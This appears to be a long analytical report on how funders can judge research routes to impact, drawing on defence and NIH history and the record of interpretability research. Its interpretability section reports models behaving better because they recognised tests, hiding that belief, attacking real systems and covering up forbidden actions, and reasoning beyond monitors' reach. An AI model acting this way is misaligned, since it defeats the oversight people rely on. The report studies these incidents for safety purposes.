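Suppose a funder backed 900 projects aimed at a product and 100 open-ended ones. Years later, investigators trace the research behind its successful products and find that they used results from 45 of the targeted projects and five of the open-ended ones. The investigators correctly report that 90% of the useful research was targeted, but both kinds of project succeeded 5% of the time. If the five open-ended successes had come from only 50 projects, the investigators would have reported the same 90%, even though open-ended projects would have succeeded twice as often as targeted ones.

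The Hindsight teams made this kind of correction once, when they compared the shares of events from universities, industry and the military's own laboratories with each group's share of applied research funding. The shares matched to within a few percentage points, so no group appeared more productive. The teams did not make the same comparison for directed and undirected research, so a reader who takes the 0.3% as a success rate is making the mistake in the example.

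Starting from successes also leaves out failures that looked the same at the start, a problem called survivorship bias. The Hindsight teams found at least four cases in which other experts doubted an idea, its originator left to find money and facilities elsewhere, and the idea became the dominant technology. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering argues that strict advance tests of cost-effectiveness would probably have stopped this work. These cases are good evidence that experts can reject an idea that later succeeds. But the teams had no way to find the researchers who ignored their critics, raised money elsewhere and turned out to be wrong, and if there were 400 of them, the critics were usually right.

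Failures are hard to study because fewer people write about them. NCSES, the US government's statistics agency for science and engineering, found that academic case studies of successful products were common but coverage of failures was less so, and its own case studies of products that failed in the market had to rely mainly on press reports. It can also be hard to say what counts as a failure in research. The Hindsight investigators gave NAVAHO, a cancelled missile, as a reason for not studying failures because it had produced so much useful technology.

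A complete list of projects would still not give a reliable rate if successes are very rare. Azoulay and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately measure how often one-in-a-thousand ideas occur in time to decide whether a programme should continue. If each project has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakthrough, a funder that backs 500 independent projects has a 61% chance of seeing none. If each project's chance is twice as high, that figure is still 37%. The funder would therefore learn little from 500 failures about which rate was right.

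### Following grants forwards

For more frequent kinds of success, it is better to start with every grant and see what follows. Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat did this for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research, in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (2017). They linked about 365,000 grants awarded over 27 years to the patents that came directly from them, and to other people's patents that cited scientific articles resulting from the grants.

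About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, and about 30% produced an article that a patent cited. So a funder that counted only its own researchers' patents would have missed most of the grants linked to patents. Li and colleagues found no systematic relationship between how basic or applied a grant was and whether a patent cited its results.

These figures are the closest thing here to a base rate, since the sample includes the roughly 70% of grants that no patent cited. But a patent citation is weak evidence of use. Lawyers and patent examiners add some citations, inventors don't necessarily rely on the articles they cite, and most patents never become treatments. Some results also reach patients without a patent, such as evidence that an old drug works better at a lower dose.

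The finding about basic research is also limited because even the most basic NIH grants come from an agency whose mission is health, and many of the researchers work in or near hospitals. The study is therefore good evidence that a funder should not mark down use-inspired basic research as unlikely to be useful, but it provides much less evidence about research by people with no use in mind.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat went further in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) and estimated how many patents NIH funding had caused. The NIH may put more money into fields that are already promising, so instead of simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded fields, they used a quirk in its funding rules. Committees organised by scientific subject score the applications, while institutes organised mostly by disease pay for them, and an application's chances depend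 on its rank within its own committee. One application can therefore be funded while an equally good one is not, and some combinations of disease and science receive more money than their merit would predict.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to about 2.7 additional patents by companies. More than half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for, so judging cancer grants only by cancer patents would miss at least half of what they produced.

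### Strategic Computing

To see how a particular forecast went wrong, we need the history of a single programme rather than a study of thousands of grants. One of the best-documented is DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, aiming to build intelligent machines. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman tell its history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). According to Azoulay and colleagues, they are the only academic researchers known to have had access to DARPA's internal archives.

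The plan presented its theory of impact as a pyramid. Better chips and shared facilities for making them would support new computers with many processors working at once. These would be fast enough for programs that could see, understand speech and reason. Three military applications were at the top: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage a fleet in battle. Each application had a customer, and its needs would determine what the layers below had to deliver.

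The people in charge disagreed about whether the technology or the applications should lead, and the published plan promised both. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to build up the underlying technology and let applications follow. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted to start with applications because they gave Congress something to pay for.

The plan also depended on a lot of extrapolation. The planners estimated that the vehicle's reasoning program would need about 6,500 hand-written rules and would have to apply 7,000 of them a second. At the time, programs of this type, known as expert systems, had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. The new program would have to run at least 70 times as fast, on a computer small enough to fit in the vehicle.

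| Part of the plan | What happened |
|---|---|
| Parallel computers | Several worked, including the Connection Machine, and helped to establish parallel computing |
| General-purpose reasoning | Expert systems stayed narrow, and no general version emerged |
| Computer vision | The vehicle could follow a road, but shadows and changes in light confused it |
| Pilot's assistant | It ran in a simulator, but not in combat aircraft |
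| Fleet management | Navy staff at Pearl Harbor used an expert system to help reassign ships |

Reasoning and vision were the technical steps that failed. Adding rules did not give expert systems common sense, so they failed on cases their developers had not foreseen. In 1985 the vehicle drove about a kilometre along a test road near Denver at roughly walking pace, which was impressive for the time but far short of crossing a battlefield.

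The links between the layers also failed. The application teams had to give demonstrations within a year or two, so they bought existing computers instead of waiting for the new ones. The designers of the new computers then had little reason to build what the vehicle needed. Roland and Shiman conclude that the goal of machine intelligence gave the programmes a shared vision but did not solve the problem of coordinating them, and they doubt that anything could have. The plan also needed all the layers to be ready together. If each of five layers had an independent 70% chance of being ready on time, there would be a 17% chance that all five were.

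The plan also had to survive changes of staff. Kahn left in 1985. Jacob Schwartz, who took over the computing office in 1987, thought the approach to AI was unpromising and cut its funding heavily. By the early 1990s the money had moved to high-performance computing, and the original goal had faded.

The initiative failed to meet its stated goal, but it paid for advances in parallel computing and speech recognition, and for Navlab, a self-driving van at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a student there, used examples to train a small neural network to steer the van, whereas the 1983 plan had relied on hand-written rules. Learning from examples later became the main way to build systems that see, understand speech and drive. The initiative therefore supported a route to its goal, although that route was not in the plan and did not reach the goal by 1993.

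Crediting the initiative with everything that followed would be too generous, since other funders also supported neural networks and the large gains came decades later. It is also unclear what would have happened without the initiative, because DARPA would probably have spent something on computing anyway. Still, a reviewer in 1983 who correctly rated the published route as unlikely to work would have been wrong to conclude that the money would produce nothing.

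### Using this record to judge an alignment project

A funder should expect some of an alignment project's benefit to come by routes the team didn't plan. The team with the test of stated reasons estimated a 0.006 chance that its planned route would reduce harm. If half the benefit of alignment research usually came by other routes, as the NIH patents suggest for medicine, the total expected benefit would be about twice what the estimate implies.

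Any proposal could have unplanned benefits, and doubling all the estimates to allow for them leaves their order unchanged. Such benefits are therefore a reason to spend more on research in general, but a poor reason to choose a particular project. An applicant who relies on them should explain why this project will produce more of them than its rivals, for example because it might release a set of test questions that other teams can use for different purposes. The Hindsight teams found evidence of this kind of reuse, with over 80% of their events used in more than one weapon.

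Unplanned results are also riskier in alignment research than in medicine. If a cancer grant leads to a drug for arthritis, the NIH has still improved somebody's health, but a more capable model that comes out of an alignment grant may do harm, as RLHF's critics argue. A safety funder should therefore count unplanned results as benefits only when it can say why they would probably reduce harm, and should count the others as harms.

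Time lags matter more in alignment than in most fields. In the Hindsight sample, basic research directed at a practical problem took a median of nine years to enter the design of a weapon, and some undirected research took 20 years or more. Those delays are tolerable if the need is permanent, as it is for a cancer drug, but alignment research may have to be ready before developers build a system dangerous enough to require it.

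The table shows the chance that a result arrives in time if such a system has a fixed chance of appearing each year. Both yearly chances are invented.

| Time until the result is in use | 10% a year | 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 81% | 56% |
| 9 years | 39% | 8% |
| 20 years | 12% | 0.3% |

At 10% a year, a 20-year project would need to do nearly seven times as much good as a two-year project to be worth the same money, and at 25%, more than 170 times as much. The choice between a quick evaluation and a mathematical theory of agents may therefore depend more on the funder's view of AI timelines than on the quality of either proposal.

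This calculation is probably too harsh on slow research. It assumes that a late result is worthless, although people might still need it after the first dangerous system appears, especially if the damage is limited. The lags also come from an era when engineers had to build and test hardware, while an alignment team can release code that a developer tries the same week. AI systems may also speed up research, but if they speed up alignment and capability research equally, alignment results will not arrive earlier relative to the danger.

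A slow project can also produce something useful before it finishes. The team studying how training shapes a model's goals might need ten years for a full account but only two to show that a common training method encourages concealment. The funder should ask when the team expects the first result that anyone could act on, and base the discount on that date.

### Did clear missions do better?

Supporters of mission-oriented research can reply that these examples are too pessimistic, because the planned route works much more often when a programme has a clear target and a single customer that will pay for the result and use it. The Hindsight figures partly support them, since a department that knew what it needed funded about 85% of the useful events with about 60% of the money. The best-known example of such a programme is the Manhattan Project, which began in 1942 and produced a working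 atomic bomb by July 1945.

The Polaris missile also supports their case. The US Navy wanted a missile it could fire from a submerged submarine, and the first submarine to carry one was at sea in 1960, about five years ahead of the original target date. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering notes that the first version used surprisingly little new technology, because the tight schedule left no time for long research. For example, the launch tubes relied mainly on torpedo technology from before 1945. Polaris is therefore good evidence that people with a clear mission can combine existing knowledge quickly, but weaker evidence that they can produce new knowledge by a deadline.

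The Manhattan Project needed new knowledge, and its route changed. In 1944 its scientists found that their gun-type design, which fired one piece of plutonium into another, would not work with the plutonium their reactors produced. They reorganised the laboratory around a different design, in which explosives crushed the plutonium from all sides. The fixed goal helped because it gave them a basis for deciding what to do when the original plan failed. Their huge budget and a second bomb design that used uranium also helped.

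NAVAHO had a clear target and a committed customer, but these were not enough for it to succeed. The Strategic Computing vehicle had a target and the Army as its intended customer, though DARPA was paying. Both programmes needed several unproven technologies to work together. The Manhattan Project did too, and it succeeded, so the number of unproven steps doesn't determine the outcome either. But it pursued two bomb designs at once, and few alignment teams would have the resources to do the same.

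Among the typical alignment projects, the production monitor is closest to the favourable case. A developer can state the catch rate and the number of false alarms it will accept, pay for part of the work and install the result itself. The study of how goals form has no agreed target and no customer, so the record of Polaris is of almost no use in judging the study's chances.

The assurances about BULLPUP, the C-141 and LANCE suggest a way to test a confident schedule. The applicant can list every component the project depends on and state where each one has already worked, and on what kind of model. A two-year estimate may be reasonable for a monitor that combines three methods already running on current models. If one of the three has worked only on a small model that researchers trained to misbehave, the estimate for that part is an extrapolation, and the funder should expect that part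 to take longer.

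## Comparing the forecast with earlier alignment research

Earlier alignment research would be a closer comparison for an alignment project than missiles or heart drugs, but the field is young, and few of its researchers wrote down how they expected their work to reduce harm before they saw the results. Interpretability is the best-documented exception. One researcher listed its possible routes to impact in 2022, another argued against nearly all of them in 2023, and the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since changed direction.

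### Twenty routes to impact

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) lists 20 arguments Neel Nanda had heard for why interpretability would reduce existential risk. Nanda, who was then at Anthropic, spent one to three hours on the list. He was writing about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a neural network has learned.

Several routes involve checking a finished model. A developer could look for signs of misalignment and release the model only if it found none, or could look specifically for deception, which Nanda thought might need much less understanding. Other routes use the same tools during training, to catch problems early or to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons. Some are scientific, such as finding laws that predict how future systems will behave. Others work through people. A real example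 of a deceptive model might convince sceptics or help bring about a slowdown, and regulators could require companies to inspect their models. The most radical is "microscope AI", in which people read out what a model has learned and never deploy it as an agent.

Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the routes. Its favourites were speeding up other alignment research by showing why models misbehave, auditing for deception, auditing in general, and finding real examples of predicted dangers. He warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

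The list specifies no users, dates or probabilities. Nanda later wrote that it is better to have many routes in mind than to work backwards carefully from one fragile theory. This is partly right, since 20 routes with independent 5% chances of working would give a 64% chance that at least one works. But most of these routes need a tool that reliably shows what a model is doing, so they would tend to fail together. A list this long is also hard to refute, since supporters can point to whichever route works.

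### The case against them

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) goes through Nanda's list item by item. Segerie taught courses on AI safety and had steered many students into interpretability. He deliberately overstated his claims so that readers could dispute precise points, which makes his claims easier to check than Nanda's.

Segerie's broadest claim was that anyone who wants to do something with interpretability could probably do it better without it. He expected that if DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would have revealed it. He thought detecting deception from a model's internals was out of reach. Evan Hubinger had devised a scale of eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two offered some protection against deception. Segerie put the field at level two.

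He also rejected the idea of listing everything a model represents and searching the list for danger. A component that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at recognising guns. A model is dangerous because of high-level abilities such as hacking, which arise from many harmless-looking parts.

Segerie preferred to read what models write. He thought the first human-level systems would have to work through their plans in text, and gave about a 60% chance to the hypothesis that this text would be readable enough to monitor. Fabien Roger, who had proposed the hypothesis, gave it 20%. Participants in this debate gave few other probabilities.

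His last complaint was about how many people were working on interpretability. At the end of one training course in June 2023, 14 of the 16 research projects were on that topic.

A later reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, points out that anyone making such a sweeping critique has to show that interpretability would fail to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority of plausible futures. A defender therefore only has to describe some plausible futures in which it helps.

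### What the laboratories found

From 2023, much of the ambitious work relied on sparse autoencoders. Researchers had found neurons that responded to seemingly unrelated things, such as both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, into "features" that each represent one concept.

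Bushnaq (2024) warned early on, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, that replacing the activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model much worse at predicting text. He estimated that it then did only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. He thought few outsiders realised this, because papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. Nanda replied that nobody yet knew how to judge an autoencoder's quality and that autoencoders might be useful anyway.

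Google DeepMind's team, which Nanda had joined, then tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful. In a 2025 update, listed among the company's outputs in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In one test, a linear probe, a much simpler detector trained directly on the model's activations, detected harmful intent in users' requests better than detectors built on the autoencoder's features. This result counted against sparse autoencoders but not against looking inside models in general, since the probe also reads a model's internals.

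In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for "pragmatic interpretability". They were disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including their own. They would now choose problems that matter for safety and measure their progress on tasks where they could tell whether they had succeeded.

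Their example of the new approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. This kind of steering can disturb a model in other ways, so 8% may not be its rate in ordinary use, but the 0% was clearly misleading.

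Anthropic's researchers also found a way to turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A closer match means the description carried more information about the activation.

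Researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the method than without it.

The weakness is that training rewards a good reconstruction even when the description is false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the descriptions may include thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods, but nobody can count on doing that for every finding from a monitor that runs on millions of conversations.

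*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes how Anthropic's team changed its priorities over the previous year. The team's main aim had been to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on such translation tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

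The shift came partly because models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needed to find out why. Reading what models write was also becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

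Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows why a complete account is difficult. When researchers ask a model the colour of grass, two features become active that both seem to mean "green". Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other doesn't change it, because that feature mostly concerns the codes programmers use for green. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten sets of three to five similar-looking features and asked which one in each set affected the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 when given only the text that activated each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when given everything the researchers could provide.

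Some researchers still defend the ambitious aim. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, including a famous example he helped to find. In 2023, his project at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a modern open model, he now estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one function. The two "green" features are also a reason for caution, because knowing what activates a component may not reveal what it does. But if Cammarata is right, the large teams left this work just as it was getting easier.

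### Scoring the early claims

The first table covers all 20 of Nanda's routes, with similar ones grouped together.

| Route in Nanda's list | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Showing why models misbehave, to speed up alignment research | Anthropic investigates real incidents this way, but there is no measure of the speed-up | Partly borne out |
| Auditing a finished model | Helped in two audits of Claude models, but cannot show that a model is safe | Partly borne out |
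| Auditing for deception | Revealed unspoken awareness of tests, but may miss a model that hides its aims well | Partly borne out |
| Finding real examples of predicted dangers | Showed a model behaving better because it recognised a test | Partly borne out |
| Using AI to interpret AI | Copies of a model now describe its activations | Partly borne out |
| Microscope AI, to avoid deploying agents | Developers deployed agents anyway | Refuted |
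| Predicting future systems or sudden jumps in ability (2 routes) | No clear success or failure | Untested |
| Using the tools to shape or check training (6 routes) | Little public evidence from leading models | Untested |
| Cooperation between developers, release norms and regulation (3 routes) | No general practice or legal duty to inspect a model's internals | Untested |
| Changing research culture, and the general value of understanding (3 routes) | Too vague to check | Cannot be scored |

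Segerie's main claims had mixed fortunes too.

| Segerie's claim | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods will probably do any job better | Ordinary tests of Sonnet 4.5 misled, and steering exposed the problem | Refuted as a general rule |
| Detecting deception from internals is out of reach | Tools catch some related behaviour, but nobody knows how they fare against a model that conceals its aims | Untested in the hardest case |
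| Listing a model's features will not show whether it is dangerous | Both large teams turned to other methods | Borne out so far |
| Written reasoning will be easier to monitor | Useful for several years, but less informative in the newest models | Partly borne out |
| Interpretability may do more for capabilities than for safety | No measure of either effect | Untested |

Nanda's group did surprisingly well. Its four favourite routes are all among the five that events have partly borne out, and it ranked microscope AI 17th of the 19 routes it rated. But researchers tend to work on the routes they favour, so the popular ones had more chances to succeed. A stricter judge might also say that events have partly borne out only one or two of the routes.

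Some of the verdicts depend on the definition of interpretability. Segerie doubted that steering a model by adding or subtracting a direction qualifies. If it doesn't, the Sonnet 4.5 audit is no longer a counterexample to his broadest claim. A funder who wants to score a theory of impact later should therefore ask the applicant to specify in advance which methods would count toward the approach's success.

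These are also outcomes rather than impacts, and even an audit that stops a release may not reduce harm. Segerie quotes an argument by Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, that an audit either clears a model that was safe anyway or stops a model like one that a less careful developer will soon build.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made bolder claims than Nanda. He suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards. He also set a goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Lindsey's assessment of the production monitors suggests that the team is still far from reaching it.

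### A bad bet, or a good one that lost

In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, interpretability researcher Dan Braun (May 2026) thanked people whose ambitious safety research had not worked out, or had not yet. He argued that jobs and funding favour modest projects, so people who try something harder deserve credit for their courage. He included projects that others could see at the time would fail, unless they were likely to be actively harmful.

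Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, wanted to limit the praise to research that had looked worthwhile in advance. He gave the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, as an example. He thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been "pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because the people working on it could have done something more useful. He also thought interpretability's air of ambition had made the research worse, and wished that researchers had adopted the pragmatic approach sooner or been more careful about claiming progress.

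Shlegeris knows interpretability research firsthand, because Redwood did it before turning to other methods. He also has a stake in the answer, since Redwood now competes with interpretability groups for people and money.

Richard Ngo gave the best general reply three years earlier, in a comment on Segerie's essay. He called this the wrong type of reasoning for novel research, because big breakthroughs open up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Nanda largely agreed. If they are right, Shlegeris is comparing the known value of the alternatives with only the foreseeable part of interpretability's value. But the alternatives might have produced surprises too, so Ngo's argument supports open-ended research in general better than it supports interpretability in particular.

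Another reply is that the people who built today's practical tools developed their skills on the ambitious programme. Anthropic and DeepMind already had large teams when they needed to know why a model had misbehaved. This reply is plausible, and the Strategic Computing Initiative similarly missed its goal but trained people and funded work that proved useful later. However, neither steering nor the method that turns activations into text requires a full account of a model's mechanisms, so a smaller field with more practical aims might have found both sooner.

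Braun's point about incentives is harder to apply here because interpretability, though ambitious, was also popular with researchers in 2023. Besides the 14 projects out of 16, Segerie reported that one organisation's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons.

Whether the investment was a bad decision depends on what people could have known at the time. Suppose that, with ten researchers, an ambitious programme has a 5% chance of producing a result worth 1,000 units, and that another 90 would raise the chance to 7%. Each researcher could produce one unit by doing something else. The first ten add 50 units on average and give up 10, so they should join the programme, but the other 90 add only 20 and give up 90, so they shouldn't. The programme will probably fail either way, and its failure would not show that the first ten were wrong to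 try.

One failure is almost no evidence of whether a bet was bad, so it is more useful to look at the warnings people had and the easy tests they could have run. Segerie complained in 2023 that a well-known paper on extracting knowledge from a model had not compared its method with simply fine-tuning the model. Bushnaq warned about autoencoders in 2024, and DeepMind compared them with linear probes in 2025. That comparison didn't require a breakthrough, so researchers could probably have made it sooner.

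On this evidence, it was reasonable to do some ambitious interpretability research, though it has mostly not succeeded yet. Attracting such a large share of newcomers to it before anyone had compared its methods with simple alternatives looks more like an avoidable mistake. Shlegeris's stronger claim that the whole investment was bad for the field requires an estimate of what those people would have achieved elsewhere, and he doesn't give one.

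### Redwood's injury filter

An earlier Redwood project had also failed, and it is better documented than the interpretability work. In 2021, Redwood published a plan to train a filter that would block every continuation in which someone gets hurt, for use with a model that continues stories. Injury was a proxy for catastrophe, and the team hoped that methods that reliably prevented injuries in the stories would help prevent catastrophes in far more capable systems.

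The method was adversarial training. People searched for injuries that the filter missed, some using a tool that suggested rewordings, and the team trained the filter on what they found. On ordinary text, only about 0.003% of the passages the filter let through contained an injury. It did much worse against people trying to beat it. According to Segerie, someone using the tool needed 13 minutes to find a failure before the training and 26 minutes afterwards, while the team had aimed for an improvement of many orders of magnitude.

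In a 2022 retrospective, Redwood admitted that the project had fallen well short of its target and produced much less alignment progress than the team had hoped. The team did not think the results showed that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could also explain them. Segerie was more willing to treat them as evidence against the method.

Because the project had a clear target, everyone could see within about a year that it had missed, but not why. The project also tested only the first step in its route to impact, which was whether the method worked. It did not work well enough, so nobody found out whether it would carry over to more capable models or whether a developer would use it. A funder could count the project as one technical failure, but not as evidence about those later steps.

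### Many theories of change, few scores

Redwood's retrospective is unusual. Arb Research's yearly review, funded by Coefficient Giving, is the fullest catalogue of the field. Its standard entry for a research agenda includes a theory of change, some researchers' names, an estimate of how many people work on the agenda, published criticisms and recent outputs. The review therefore gives a theory of change for nearly every agenda, but the standard entry has no section on whether the previous year's theory held up.

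Some of these theories of change would be hard to score anyway. Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* entry covers 30 to 60 full-time researchers, and its theory of change is to explore alternative conceptual frameworks and methods from physics, "Or be 'pragmatic'." No result could contradict that, though it may be the best anyone could write for a catch-all of unrelated projects. The *Reverse engineering* entry counts 100 to 200 people working on the ambitious programme and lists eight critiques, including DeepMind's announcement that it was leaving the programme. The critiques show that the agenda is in dispute, but not which of its predictions failed.

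In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues argue that the field's main problem is a lack of suitable evaluation criteria. They propose judging interpretability research by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field. There is also unused material to score. *Impact stories for model internals* describes a 2023 workshop session in which researchers discussed what their work was for, and someone could now ask them whether it served that purpose.

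Anthropic has published one forecast that comes close to what a funder would want. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or beat the combined efforts of everyone in the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such flaws. Anthropic explained how it would compare the two, stated "moderate confidence", and reported that it had met the goal on 6 October.

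This is a good model for forecasting an output because it had a date, a test and a published result. But Anthropic judged its own work, the goal was less than a year away, and it is unclear whether "moderate confidence" meant 50% or 80%. The company also didn't have to forecast whether fewer people would misuse its models as a result.

### How far a funder can rely on this record

These cases can't provide a base rate. Five of Nanda's 20 routes were partly borne out, but the routes are arguments about a whole field rather than individual projects, and several depend on the same few tools and audits. Redwood's filter and Anthropic's goal add two more cases that have little in common with the others. Even ten independent failures in a row would do little to distinguish a 1% chance of success per project from a 10% chance, because they would be only 2.6 times as likely at 1%.

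The cases are also a biased sample. People list routes to impact for research they already like, and most failed projects never get a retrospective. Arb Research admits that its reviews mostly capture work that is easy to describe and turn into a paper. Braun planned a long list of ambitious research that hadn't succeeded, but dropped it because he felt uncomfortable including or leaving out people's work without a more thorough analysis. The field therefore has no list of failed projects, which a funder would need to estimate a new project's chance of success.

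A few cases can still show what is possible. Interpretability went from a list of hoped-for uses to monitors in production in less than five years, faster than the median of nine years that Project Hindsight found for basic research aimed at a military need. Nanda's group picked out several promising routes in advance, so forecasts in this field may have some value. But the method many researchers were counting on did worse than a much simpler one when somebody compared them.

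That last case suggests that a funder could require the applicant to compare the method with the simplest alternative within the first few months, which should take little work. For the invented test of a model's stated reasons, the alternative might be a linear probe that reads the activations directly. If the probe detects hidden influences just as well, a developer has little reason to adopt the test.

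The team should also reconsider its estimate of a 0.5 chance that the test will still work on newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra still write out their reasoning, but if newer models do more of their reasoning where nobody can read it, a safety team may stop relying on stated reasons before the two-year project ends. It would then have no use for a test of whether those reasons are complete.

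## Choosing who decides

After a funder has read a team's route to impact, called the intended user and looked up similar work, someone has to decide whether to fund the project. The funder can ask outside experts to score the proposals and fund the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out, which is the usual form of peer review. It can hire a program manager who reads the experts' reviews but doesn't have to follow them. Or it can leave the decision to a grantmaker on its staff, who investigates the project, asks a few people they trust and gets a colleague's approval.

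Public funders mostly use peer review, so researchers know far more about panels than about the alternatives.

### Whether panels can predict results

The NIH turns its panels' scores into percentiles, where 0 is the best, and funds applications mostly in that order. Its records of more than 130,000 grants from 1980 to 2008 are the best evidence that panels can tell which projects will do well. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports that, among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-up patents. These differences hold among applicants with similar publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers had noticed something that the applicants' CVs would not have shown.

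But a funder needs this information most when choosing between good proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If the NIH had funded only half of these projects, choosing by score, a project in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

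Both results can be true because citation counts vary so much between grants. Grants in the full set averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15% difference is about 44 citations, which is small compared with that variation. A funder that makes thousands of grants gains from a difference of that size, but one that makes ten would hardly notice it.

Both analyses cover only projects that the NIH funded. This is reasonable, since a rejected project may produce little simply because it has no money, but it makes panels look worse at judging quality than they are. Suppose scores and quality both follow a bell curve, and scores account for 25% of the variation in quality among all applicants. Among the top fifth by score, they would account for only about 7%, because scores vary much less within that group. The same calculation converts Fang and colleagues' 1% for funded projects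 to about 4% for all applicants. This estimate is rough because citations don't follow a bell curve, but it suggests that leaving out rejected applicants doesn't fully explain why the panels' scores predicted so little.

We also can't tell from a sample of funded projects how many excellent ones a panel rejected. One small clue comes from the roughly 1% of the NIH grants that scored worse than 50, which NIH staff made an exception to fund. These grants did better than their scores suggested, so the staff had probably seen merit that the panels missed. But the staff picked them because they looked exceptional, so we can't infer from them how the thousands of other applications with bad scores would have done.

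Fang and colleagues propose that panels only identify the best 20% of applications. The funder would then choose among these at random or according to its own priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its grant programmes. A lottery wouldn't improve the average choice, but it would save reviewers the work of ranking proposals they can't tell apart.

All of this concerns citations. A panel that predicted citations perfectly might still be bad at predicting whether a safety team will use a test.

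### Why reviewers disagree

If reviewers disagree about the same proposals, their scores can hardly be a reliable guide to results. Real NIH reviews are confidential, so Elizabeth Pier and colleagues set up imitation panels, in which 43 reviewers judged 25 NIH applications. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* reports that reviewers of the same proposal did not agree at all. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores to proposals in which they had found more weaknesses, but reviewers differed widely in how harshly they scored a given number of weaknesses.

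Discussion made reviewers agree more with others on their panel, but it didn't make panels agree with each other. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels. A funder that sees only one panel could easily mistake its consensus for a reliable verdict, when another panel would have reached a different one.

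Reviewers at some real funders do better than this. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliability ranging from 0.50 to 0.65. A reliability of 1 would mean that scores differed only because the applications did, and researchers usually count 0.75 as good. The Norwegian funders probably received many weak applications, which are easier to judge. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the best ones.

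Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' stable habits, such as harsh marking, accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Experts in an application's subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

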